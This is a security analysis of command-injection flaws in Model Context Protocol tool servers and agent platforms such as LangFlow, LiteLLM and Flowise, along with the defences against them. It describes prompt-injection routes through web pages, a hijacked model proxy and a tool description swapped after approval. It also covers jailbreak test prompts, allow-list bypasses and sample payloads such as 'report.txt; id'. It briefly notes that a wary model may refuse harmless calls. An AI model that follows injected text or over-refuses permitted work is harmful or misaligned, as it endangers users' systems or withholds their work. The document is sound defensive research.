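#### Whether anyone has attacked it

Attackers have exploited LangFlow. On 30 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed six LangFlow flaws in its catalog of flaws with evidence of exploitation. The catalog did not include either of the two critical flaws from the October bulletin. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, has a module for one of those two, but the module only connects and lists the tools.

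The earliest of the six, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone run code by sending it to a LangFlow web address meant for checking Python code. CISA listed it on 5 May 2025, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), and Trent adds that ransomware groups used the flaw. CISA added the most recent, CVE-2026-9198, to the catalog in August 2026. According to a post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), it combines the automatic login with the same code checker.

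Other reports from that summer cover similar weaknesses. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) describes attacks through CVE-2026-0768, which lets strangers run Python code. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports attackers looking for credentials. CrowdSec's *Langflow Path Traversal Exposes JWT Signing Key to Unauthenticated Attackers* (2026) reports that 275 internet addresses tried to exploit a file-reading flaw between 19 and 31 August. That flaw can reveal the key Langflow uses to sign its login tokens.

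These accounts show that criminals look for LangFlow servers and break into them, so a launch-configuration flaw on such a server is a serious risk. None of the accounts describes an attack through a launch configuration or a tool call.

### Where 200,000 vulnerable instances came from

OX Security reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances, but doesn't explain either figure.

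The 7,000 figure could be a real count, since anyone can look for public servers with an internet scanner, but it isn't clear what OX counted. If the 7,000 are tool servers, most of them don't have the flaw OX describes, which is in products that *start* tool servers on someone's instructions. A tool server that only answers HTTP requests may never start another program. If they are installations of products such as LangFlow, the number is relevant, but OX would still need to know how many ran a vulnerable version and let a stranger reach the settings.

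The second figure is almost 29 times the first and must be an extrapolation, not a count of machines that OX tested. The words "up to" also make it an upper limit. OX is less cautious in its headline, where it writes that a design choice "exposes" up to 200,000 servers to complete takeover.

The results OX measured are smaller and more convincing. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and its announcement lists CVE numbers for ten products.

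The security company Wiz has measured exposure for one product, LiteLLM. Its researchers scanned about 3,000 internet-facing installations, and *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of them, nearly 300, either accepted the default master key or required no authentication. The researchers also found that LiteLLM's protocol address accepted any made-up token as a valid login, and they confirmed this on hundreds of installations. A separate flaw let someone who had logged in run code as root.

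### Whether local servers are out of reach

Most of this arguably doesn't apply to the typical tool server. A stdio server doesn't listen on any network, so it has no outside caller. *Exposed by Design* excludes stdio servers for that reason and acknowledges that they may be the majority.

Trend Micro's reviewers applied the same reasoning to the stdio servers among the 56.4% of cases they set aside as irrelevant in context. In other cases in that group, an AI agent had flagged a database injection that let a caller change data, but the server already allowed callers to make those changes.

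Setting such cases aside is a sound way to keep a survey from overstating how many flaws are exploitable. But Oliveira and Fiser accept that some of the remote-code-execution flaws in this group may be exploitable, and they describe a way to reach a stdio server without planting text for the agent to read.

In one scenario, a company's agents send their requests to a language model through a shared proxy. An attacker who takes over the proxy redirects those requests to their own model. That model replies with tool calls, which the agent on the user's laptop carries out because they look like any other reply from its usual model. If one of the tools has a command injection flaw, the attacker can use it to run commands inside the company's private network.

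This attack is plausible because such proxies can be easy to break into. LiteLLM is one, and Wiz could have logged in to nearly one in ten of those it scanned. The attack might not require the flawed handler, since a hostile model could call `run_command` directly if the session offers it and nobody has to approve the call. Neither Wiz nor Trend Micro reports seeing the full attack.

An outside caller can't connect directly to a stdio server, but text from outside can still reach it through the agent, for example from a web page that the agent reads or from a hijacked model. Both routes take an attacker more work than sending a request to an open web address, and a severity score for a stdio flaw should reflect that.

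### Demonstrations and real attacks

The strongest evidence that criminals look for tool servers comes from honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Wiz's decoys recorded attacks on LiteLLM and tool servers, including command execution, credential theft and cryptomining. Two days later, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA had added LiteLLM to its catalog of exploited flaws.

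A honeypot can show that attackers are trying to break into servers, but not how many real servers they have broken into. The commands attackers run on a honeypot also don't necessarily involve injection, because an attacker who finds an open shell tool can call it directly.

| Target | Best evidence of attack |
|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | Demonstration |
| MCPJam | Exercise on a practice machine |
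| mcp-remote | Demonstration by JFrog |
| OpenCode sign-in | Demonstration by Pillar Security |
| Platforms in OX's research | Commands run by OX on six live platforms |
| LangFlow's stdio launcher | Published flaw, no reported attack |
| LangFlow's login and code checker | Real attacks, listed by CISA |
| LiteLLM | Real attacks, listed by CISA |
| Tool servers on the internet | Attacks on decoys |

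The reported attacks are all on software with a web address. Such software is the easiest for attackers to find, but defenders can also see attacks on it. A honeypot on the internet will never record an attacker using a bug report to get an agent on somebody's laptop to run a command, and the victim may have no reason to connect a stolen login key with something the agent read a week earlier. The lack of reported attacks on stdio servers is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe.

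## Which defences stop command execution

Each view of where the fault lies implies a different remedy. If the server code is at fault, repairing the handlers should stop the attacks. If the launch configuration is at fault, products should restrict what a configuration can start. If the agent is at fault, a model with better instructions should refuse to pass on hostile text. Containers are useful whichever view is right, because they limit the harm after an attack has worked.

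### Five versions of the folder search

The repaired `find_file`, which passes its arguments as a list, still allows argument injection and path traversal. The table shows the effect of further changes. The strict pattern, from the schema example, accepts only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, and requires a letter or digit at the start.

| Version of `find_file` | `report.txt; id` | `-aR` | `../payroll` |
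|---|---|---|---|
| Shell string | Runs `id` | Lists every subfolder | Lists the other folder |
| Argument list | Blocked | Lists every subfolder | Lists the other folder |
| Argument list with `--` | Blocked | Blocked | Lists the other folder |
| Argument list with the strict pattern | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Python's own file functions with a folder check | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

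The pattern would block all three values even if the handler still used a shell, so a developer might add the pattern and keep the shell. If someone then complains that the tool rejects `quarterly report.txt`, the developer might allow spaces, and `drafts -aR` would pass the check. The shell splits it at the space, and on Linux `ls` accepts options after a name. If the notes folder has a subfolder called `drafts`, the caller gets a listing of everything in it, including hidden files. With an argument list, the same value is the name of a file that doesn't exist. It makes sense to use both the pattern and an argument list, because people loosen patterns over time.

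In *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, a post on the company Archestra's blog, Chi recommends the same two defences, an argument list and a pattern that accepts only GitHub addresses, for a tool that copies a Git repository from an address the model supplies. Chi says they "close" this class of flaw. They probably do for that tool, but the argument list wouldn't be enough by itself, because Git could read an address that begins with a dash as an option, and only the pattern rules that out.

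The last row of the table starts no program at all. Python can look up a file's size and date without help from `ls`:

```python
from datetime import datetime
from pathlib import Path

NOTES = Path("/srv/notes").resolve()

def find_file(filename):
    path = (NOTES / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(NOTES) or not path.is_file():
        return "No such note"
    info = path.stat()
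    return f"{path.name}: {info.st_size} bytes, {datetime.fromtimestamp(info.st_mtime)}"
```

The handler first calls `resolve()`, which finds the file's real location by following any `..` or link in the path. It then checks that this location is inside the notes folder. If it checked before resolving the path, a link inside the folder could lead it outside. This version also accepts spaces and accented letters.

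A library isn't always safer than a command-line program. Switching from a library to the command-line program closed one of the path flaws in Anthropic's Git server. But a handler doesn't need to run `ls` just to get a file's size.

The right check depends on what an argument is for. Ananto and colleagues point out that a file path and a web address can both have the type "string", but the path has to stay inside a folder and the address may need limits on where it leads. They found verified bugs of all kinds in 343 of the 3,405 tools they tested, about one in ten, so developers evidently leave out many of these checks.

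Clients need safe code too. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids clients from opening a sign-in address through a shell and tells them to accept only web addresses. Avoiding the shell would have prevented the flaws in mcp-remote and OpenCode.

Most of the code repairs for command injection that Shi and colleagues examined held, and a sound repair works against every caller. This strongly supports the coding-error view. But these repairs don't address `run_command` or a launch configuration that takes effect before any handler exists.

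### Flowise and the permitted programs

Flowise is an open-source platform for building agents in a visual editor. Its developers have tried harder than most to restrict launch commands. Flowise's Custom MCP tool lets a user supply a launch configuration, which the platform runs on its own server. According to Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)*, the developers added checks that were on by default. These allowed only `node`, `npx`, `python`, `python3` and `docker` as commands, rejected shell characters and suspicious file paths in the arguments, and stopped users from changing certain environment variables.

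Every program on that list can run other code. `npx` downloads a package and runs it, so an attacker could publish a package and name it in the configuration. Obsidian Security stresses that this attack used the feature as intended, to start a package. OX Security separately found an option that makes `npx` run a command directly. Both findings received the same CVE number, and OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* lists the flaw as fixed in version 3.1.0.

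Flowise's fix was a list of forbidden options, but NVD's *CVE-2026-56274* (2026) records that the list was incomplete and that a user with any role could bypass it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69263* describes how users could switch on a forbidden option through an environment variable, because Flowise blocked only four variables by name. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73601* describes other variables that also worked, and another bypass that used the folder where the program starts.

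| CVE number | What a user could still do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40933 | Have a permitted program run a command or a downloaded package | 3.1.0 |
| CVE-2026-56274 | Use dangerous options that the new list missed | 3.1.2 |
| CVE-2026-69263 | Set a forbidden option through an environment variable | 3.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-73601 | Misuse other environment variables or the starting folder | 3.1.3 |

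Obsidian Security knew about the environment variable and chose not to report it, arguing that fixing bypasses one at a time would never end. The argument is sound, but the company also published a working example while version 3.1.2 was the newest. It did tell readers how to turn the feature off.

The attacker doesn't need an account. Flowise users share their designs as files, and a design can contain a launch configuration. When a user imports a design, the editor requests its list of tools from the server, which has to start the configured program to get it. The command therefore runs before the user has saved or approved anything.

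A list of allowed program names doesn't stop command execution if any program on it can be made to run arbitrary commands. To be safe, the list has to fix the whole launch configuration, including the arguments, environment variables and working directory. Users can then select an entry by its label but can't write any part of the command. OX Security's proposed preset list would work this way if developers wrote the entries in full.

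Disabling stdio works better than filtering it. The flaw didn't affect Flowise's hosted service, which had stdio disabled. People who run Flowise themselves can disable it by setting `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL=sse`. LiteLLM instead now lets only administrators reach the code that starts servers. Administrators can still run any command, but they usually have that ability anyway.

Flowise flagged known dangers for more than a year without making the feature safe, which supports the view that the launch configuration is a separate problem. This doesn't show that the protocol is to blame, because Flowise's hosted service and LiteLLM both dealt with the problem without changing the protocol or its kits.

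### A warning in the tool description

If the agent is at fault, the remedy is to make the model more careful. Shi and colleagues built SpellSmith to do this without changing the server's code. It guesses from a tool's name, description and schema which arguments could carry an attack. It then rewrites the description to describe the danger and specify which requests the model should refuse. Before each call, the model must also check whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments look dangerous.

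The test used GPT-4o and 792 attack prompts based on the paper's collection of disclosed flaws. The prompts covered 130 tools and used ten known styles of jailbreak, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of prompts, counting a prompt as successful if it worked at least once. The paper's figures are consistent with three attempts per prompt.

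| Tool description | Successful prompts, no self-check | Successful prompts, with self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 506 (63.89%) | 25 (3.16%) |
| With a general warning | 225 (28.41%) | 12 (1.52%) |
| With a warning about the wrong flaw | 101 (12.75%) | 4 (0.51%) |
| With SpellSmith's warning | 72 (9.09%) | 1 (0.13%) |

Most of the drop from 506 prompts to one comes from the self-check, which reduces the number to 25 with no change to the descriptions. A warning about the wrong flaw works nearly as well as one about the right flaw, which suggests that the warnings work mainly by making the model more suspicious in general, and less by identifying the particular risk.

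A model that is wary of attacks may also refuse harmless requests. Shi and colleagues report no test with harmless prompts, and a model that refused every call would have scored a perfect 0%. They also report no figures for overhead. The self-check adds a model turn to every tool call, and the rewritten descriptions take up space. In their collection, the average description was 55 tokens (a token is a word or a short piece of text), while those that contained security advice averaged 264. If SpellSmith's descriptions were that long, rewriting every tool on ten typical servers from the collection would add about 39,000 tokens to a session.

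The paper's introduction describes an adversarial evaluation across several models, but the experiments test only one model, which was old by late 2026, against attackers who didn't change their prompts in response to the defence. VIPER-MCP would be a harder test, because it rewrites a prompt each time the agent refuses or alters it. Until somebody runs such a test, the 0.13% success rate applies only to attackers who didn't know about the defence.

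A server author gets only part of the benefit, because they can publish better descriptions but the self-check has to run in the agent, which belongs to someone else. With the better descriptions alone, 72 attack prompts still worked.

The most serious objection is that anyone who can send a `tools/call` request straight to the server bypasses the model, and with it the descriptions and the self-check. The testing program in *Exposed by Design* called tools this way. SpellSmith could therefore help Maria with a local server whose code she can't change, but it doesn't protect a server on an open web address.

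The code of `run_command` has no flaw to fix, so checking the user's intent is one of the few defences available. SpellSmith's benchmark doesn't show whether the self-check would detect that a command came from a web page rather than from Maria, because the benchmark consists of flawed tools and puts the attack in the user's own prompt.

### What a container keeps in

Containment can work even when nobody has found the flaw. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), published at a software-engineering conference in July 2026, measured how well it works. The AgentBound system runs each tool server in a Docker container. A short file lists what the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular folders and web addresses, and AgentBound blocks everything else.

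They wrote a malicious server that tries to steal a private login key and ran it in three ways:

| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The server read the key and sent it out |
| No network access | The server read the key but couldn't send it |
| No access to the key file either | The server couldn't read the key |

The network limit would also help against an injected command, because it removes the easy way to send stolen data out. It wouldn't stop the command from deleting the files it can reach.

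Bühler and colleagues then tried existing sets of malicious and vulnerable servers, and AgentBound stopped nine attacks, including two from servers that secretly contacted a different web address from the one they advertised. It didn't stop an SQL injection, because the server needed access to its database. It also didn't stop a tool description that told the model to redirect payments through a permitted service. According to the paper, AgentBound prevents every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the server's permissions, but that is close to the definition of a sandbox. The 14 test servers are too few to show how many real attacks stay within the permissions.

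Running a server in a container adds little delay. In the paper's timings, it added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to the server's start and less than a millisecond to each later operation.

Setting the permissions is more work. Of 296 popular servers, 83% needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files, according to AI-generated permission files. A server that can read any file and contact any address can steal a key, so the protection comes from naming the exact folders and addresses it may use. Two of the researchers wrote permission files for 48 servers by hand in 16 hours, or about 20 minutes each. The AI-generated versions matched theirs on 96.5% of the individual permissions. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from only the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 of whom accepted the file.

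AgentBound installs the server's package before it turns on the network limits, so a malicious package could use the network during installation. All of its protection also depends on Docker and the Linux kernel having no flaw that lets a program escape the container.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives good defaults for people who configure containers themselves. The container's files should be read-only except in named folders, and it should connect only to approved network addresses. It should inherit no login keys or environment variables from the host. Limits on memory and processor time keep a hijacked server from using all of the machine's resources.

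### Why root in a container is a smaller prize

On an ordinary Linux computer, root can read every user's files, replace any program and install software that runs at startup. A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. Root inside it controls everything in that view and, if the container works properly, nothing else. An attacker who became root in Bytebot's container couldn't simply open the files on the computer running it. The owner could also delete the container and start a clean one, which is much easier than cleaning a whole computer.

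An attacker who runs commands inside a container can still take whatever it holds. Obsidian Security notes that Flowise often runs as root in a container, and that an intruder there can read every stored credential and reach every connected service. These services typically include databases and cloud accounts. On an agent platform, the stored keys may be worth more than the machine, and a key that can delete a company's customer records works just as well from inside the container.

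Running the server as root also makes it easier to escape the container. Containers share the host's kernel, and root can reach more of the kernel's features than an ordinary account can, so an attacker can exploit more kernel flaws. Some settings make escape trivial, such as sharing the host's entire disk with the container or giving the container control of Docker. Running the server under an ordinary account inside the container takes little effort and removes some of this risk.

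### Separate keys and a login

Since a container doesn't protect the keys inside it, each server should have its own keys, with as few rights as possible. A server that only looks up data needs a read-only database account. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more only when an operation needs them. This limits the damage from any kind of flaw, including those a sandbox can't detect. With a read-only account, the SQL injection that got past AgentBound could still have exposed data but couldn't have changed it.

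Requiring a login keeps strangers from calling a remote server directly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 (30%) used OAuth and 2,312 (29%) used fixed tokens or keys. The other 3,233 (41%) used neither, and the study reports that many servers expose their tools without any authentication. *Exposed by Design* found a much lower share with OAuth, but its testing program could work only with servers that didn't reject it.

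The protocol's guidance for local servers suggests stdio, or a token if the server listens for HTTP requests. A token would stop another program or a hostile web page from calling `find_file` on Maria's laptop, but Maria's own agent has the token and could still pass a stranger's text to the server.

### Approving a command and keeping it the same

Under SEP-1024, Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact launch command before running it. This helps only if the command keeps its meaning afterwards. Many local servers start through `npx`, and a name without a version lets the package's owner decide what runs next month:

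```
npx example-notes-server          usually the newest version
npx example-notes-server@1.4.2    always version 1.4.2
```

Pinning a server's package to one version prevents a thief who takes over the owner's account from slipping new code into the server by publishing a new version. The package may still depend on other packages whose versions can change, so users also need a lock file, which records the version of every package. Users can't pin a remote server, because its provider can change the code at any time.

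The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that a server the user has already approved can often change its abilities without new approval. The guidance cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The hostile description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

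Changes are common enough to matter. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked the protocol's official registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server records changed within 30 days. If Maria had ten servers and their records changed independently, the chance of at least one change in a month would be about 72%. Most changes are presumably harmless updates, and Bharti measured registry records rather than the servers' code or tool descriptions, so the figure doesn't show how often servers become malicious.

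Storing a fingerprint of the approved text and asking for a new review whenever the fingerprint changes works better than rechecking only the servers that change most. Bharti calculated that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the new description changes among servers already seen. Clients could use fingerprints in the same way for tool descriptions and launch commands.

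Pinning a server to one version also keeps that version's flaws. A user who stayed on an old release of Anthropic's Git server would have missed the later fixes. Users who pin versions have to read what changed and update each server themselves, and few people do that for ten servers.

#### What registries can check

A registry could examine servers before anyone installs them. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a related case, the registry of "skills" for the open-source agent OpenClaw. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can load. *After the Party* (2026) compared the registry's three scanners: a language model, a program that analyses code, and the malware service VirusTotal. All three gave a verdict on 61,990 listings.

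At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these (39%), but all three agreed on only 446 (0.7%). A registry would lose more than a third of its listings if it removed everything flagged, but almost none if it required all three scanners to agree. Some disagreement is reasonable because the scanners look at different things, but a user who sees a "passed" label can't tell which scanner to believe. A clean result also wouldn't rule out command injection, because a scanner that looks for malicious code may well pass a non-malicious handler that contains a shell string.

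### What the government guidance adds

The NSA published its document on 20 May 2026. Three weeks earlier, CISA (2026) had announced more general advice on adopting AI agents, which it wrote with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Much of the NSA's advice is about containment. The agency recommends running tools in a sandbox with only the access they need, and sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only specific addresses. It also recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their servers with version numbers and known flaws, log every tool call with its exact parameters, and scan their own networks for unapproved servers. A company that followed this advice would probably find a server left open on `0.0.0.0` before an outsider did.

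To prevent command injection, the guidance tells developers to check every input against a schema and an expected range, but it doesn't explain how to start a program without a shell, which is the more dependable fix. It also recommends signing messages. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it would still be valid if the agent had picked up `report.txt; id` from a web page.

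The NSA prefers local servers for private data, to reduce leaks by keeping the data off other people's computers. But a local server usually runs under the user's own account, where an injected command can do the most harm, so the advice makes sense only together with the sandbox that the NSA also recommends.

### An order of measures

A server author can remove the flaw, so the code comes first:

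1. Use a library function if one does the job. Otherwise, start the program with an argument list and no shell.
2. Put `--` before any value from a caller if the program supports it, and reject values that begin with a dash if it doesn't. For file paths, work out the real location and then check the folder.
3. Decide what each argument may contain, write it into the schema and enforce it in the handler.
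4. If the server accepts HTTP requests, require a login. If it's meant for local use, listen only on `127.0.0.1`.
5. Publish a container setup that runs under an ordinary account and doesn't need the user's home folder.
6. Add security advice to the tool descriptions. It may help against prompt injection, but it can't replace any of the steps above.

Someone who installs servers usually can't judge or repair the code, so containment moves to the top:

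1. Install only the servers that the work requires, and choose ones whose maintainers still release fixes.
2. Run each server in a container that can see only the folders and web addresses it needs.
3. Give it its own keys with the fewest possible rights.
4. Read the whole launch command before approving it, and fix the version.
5. Keep manual approval for shell commands and for any change to the agent's own settings.
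6. Check for security updates regularly, and review a server again when its launch command or tool descriptions change.
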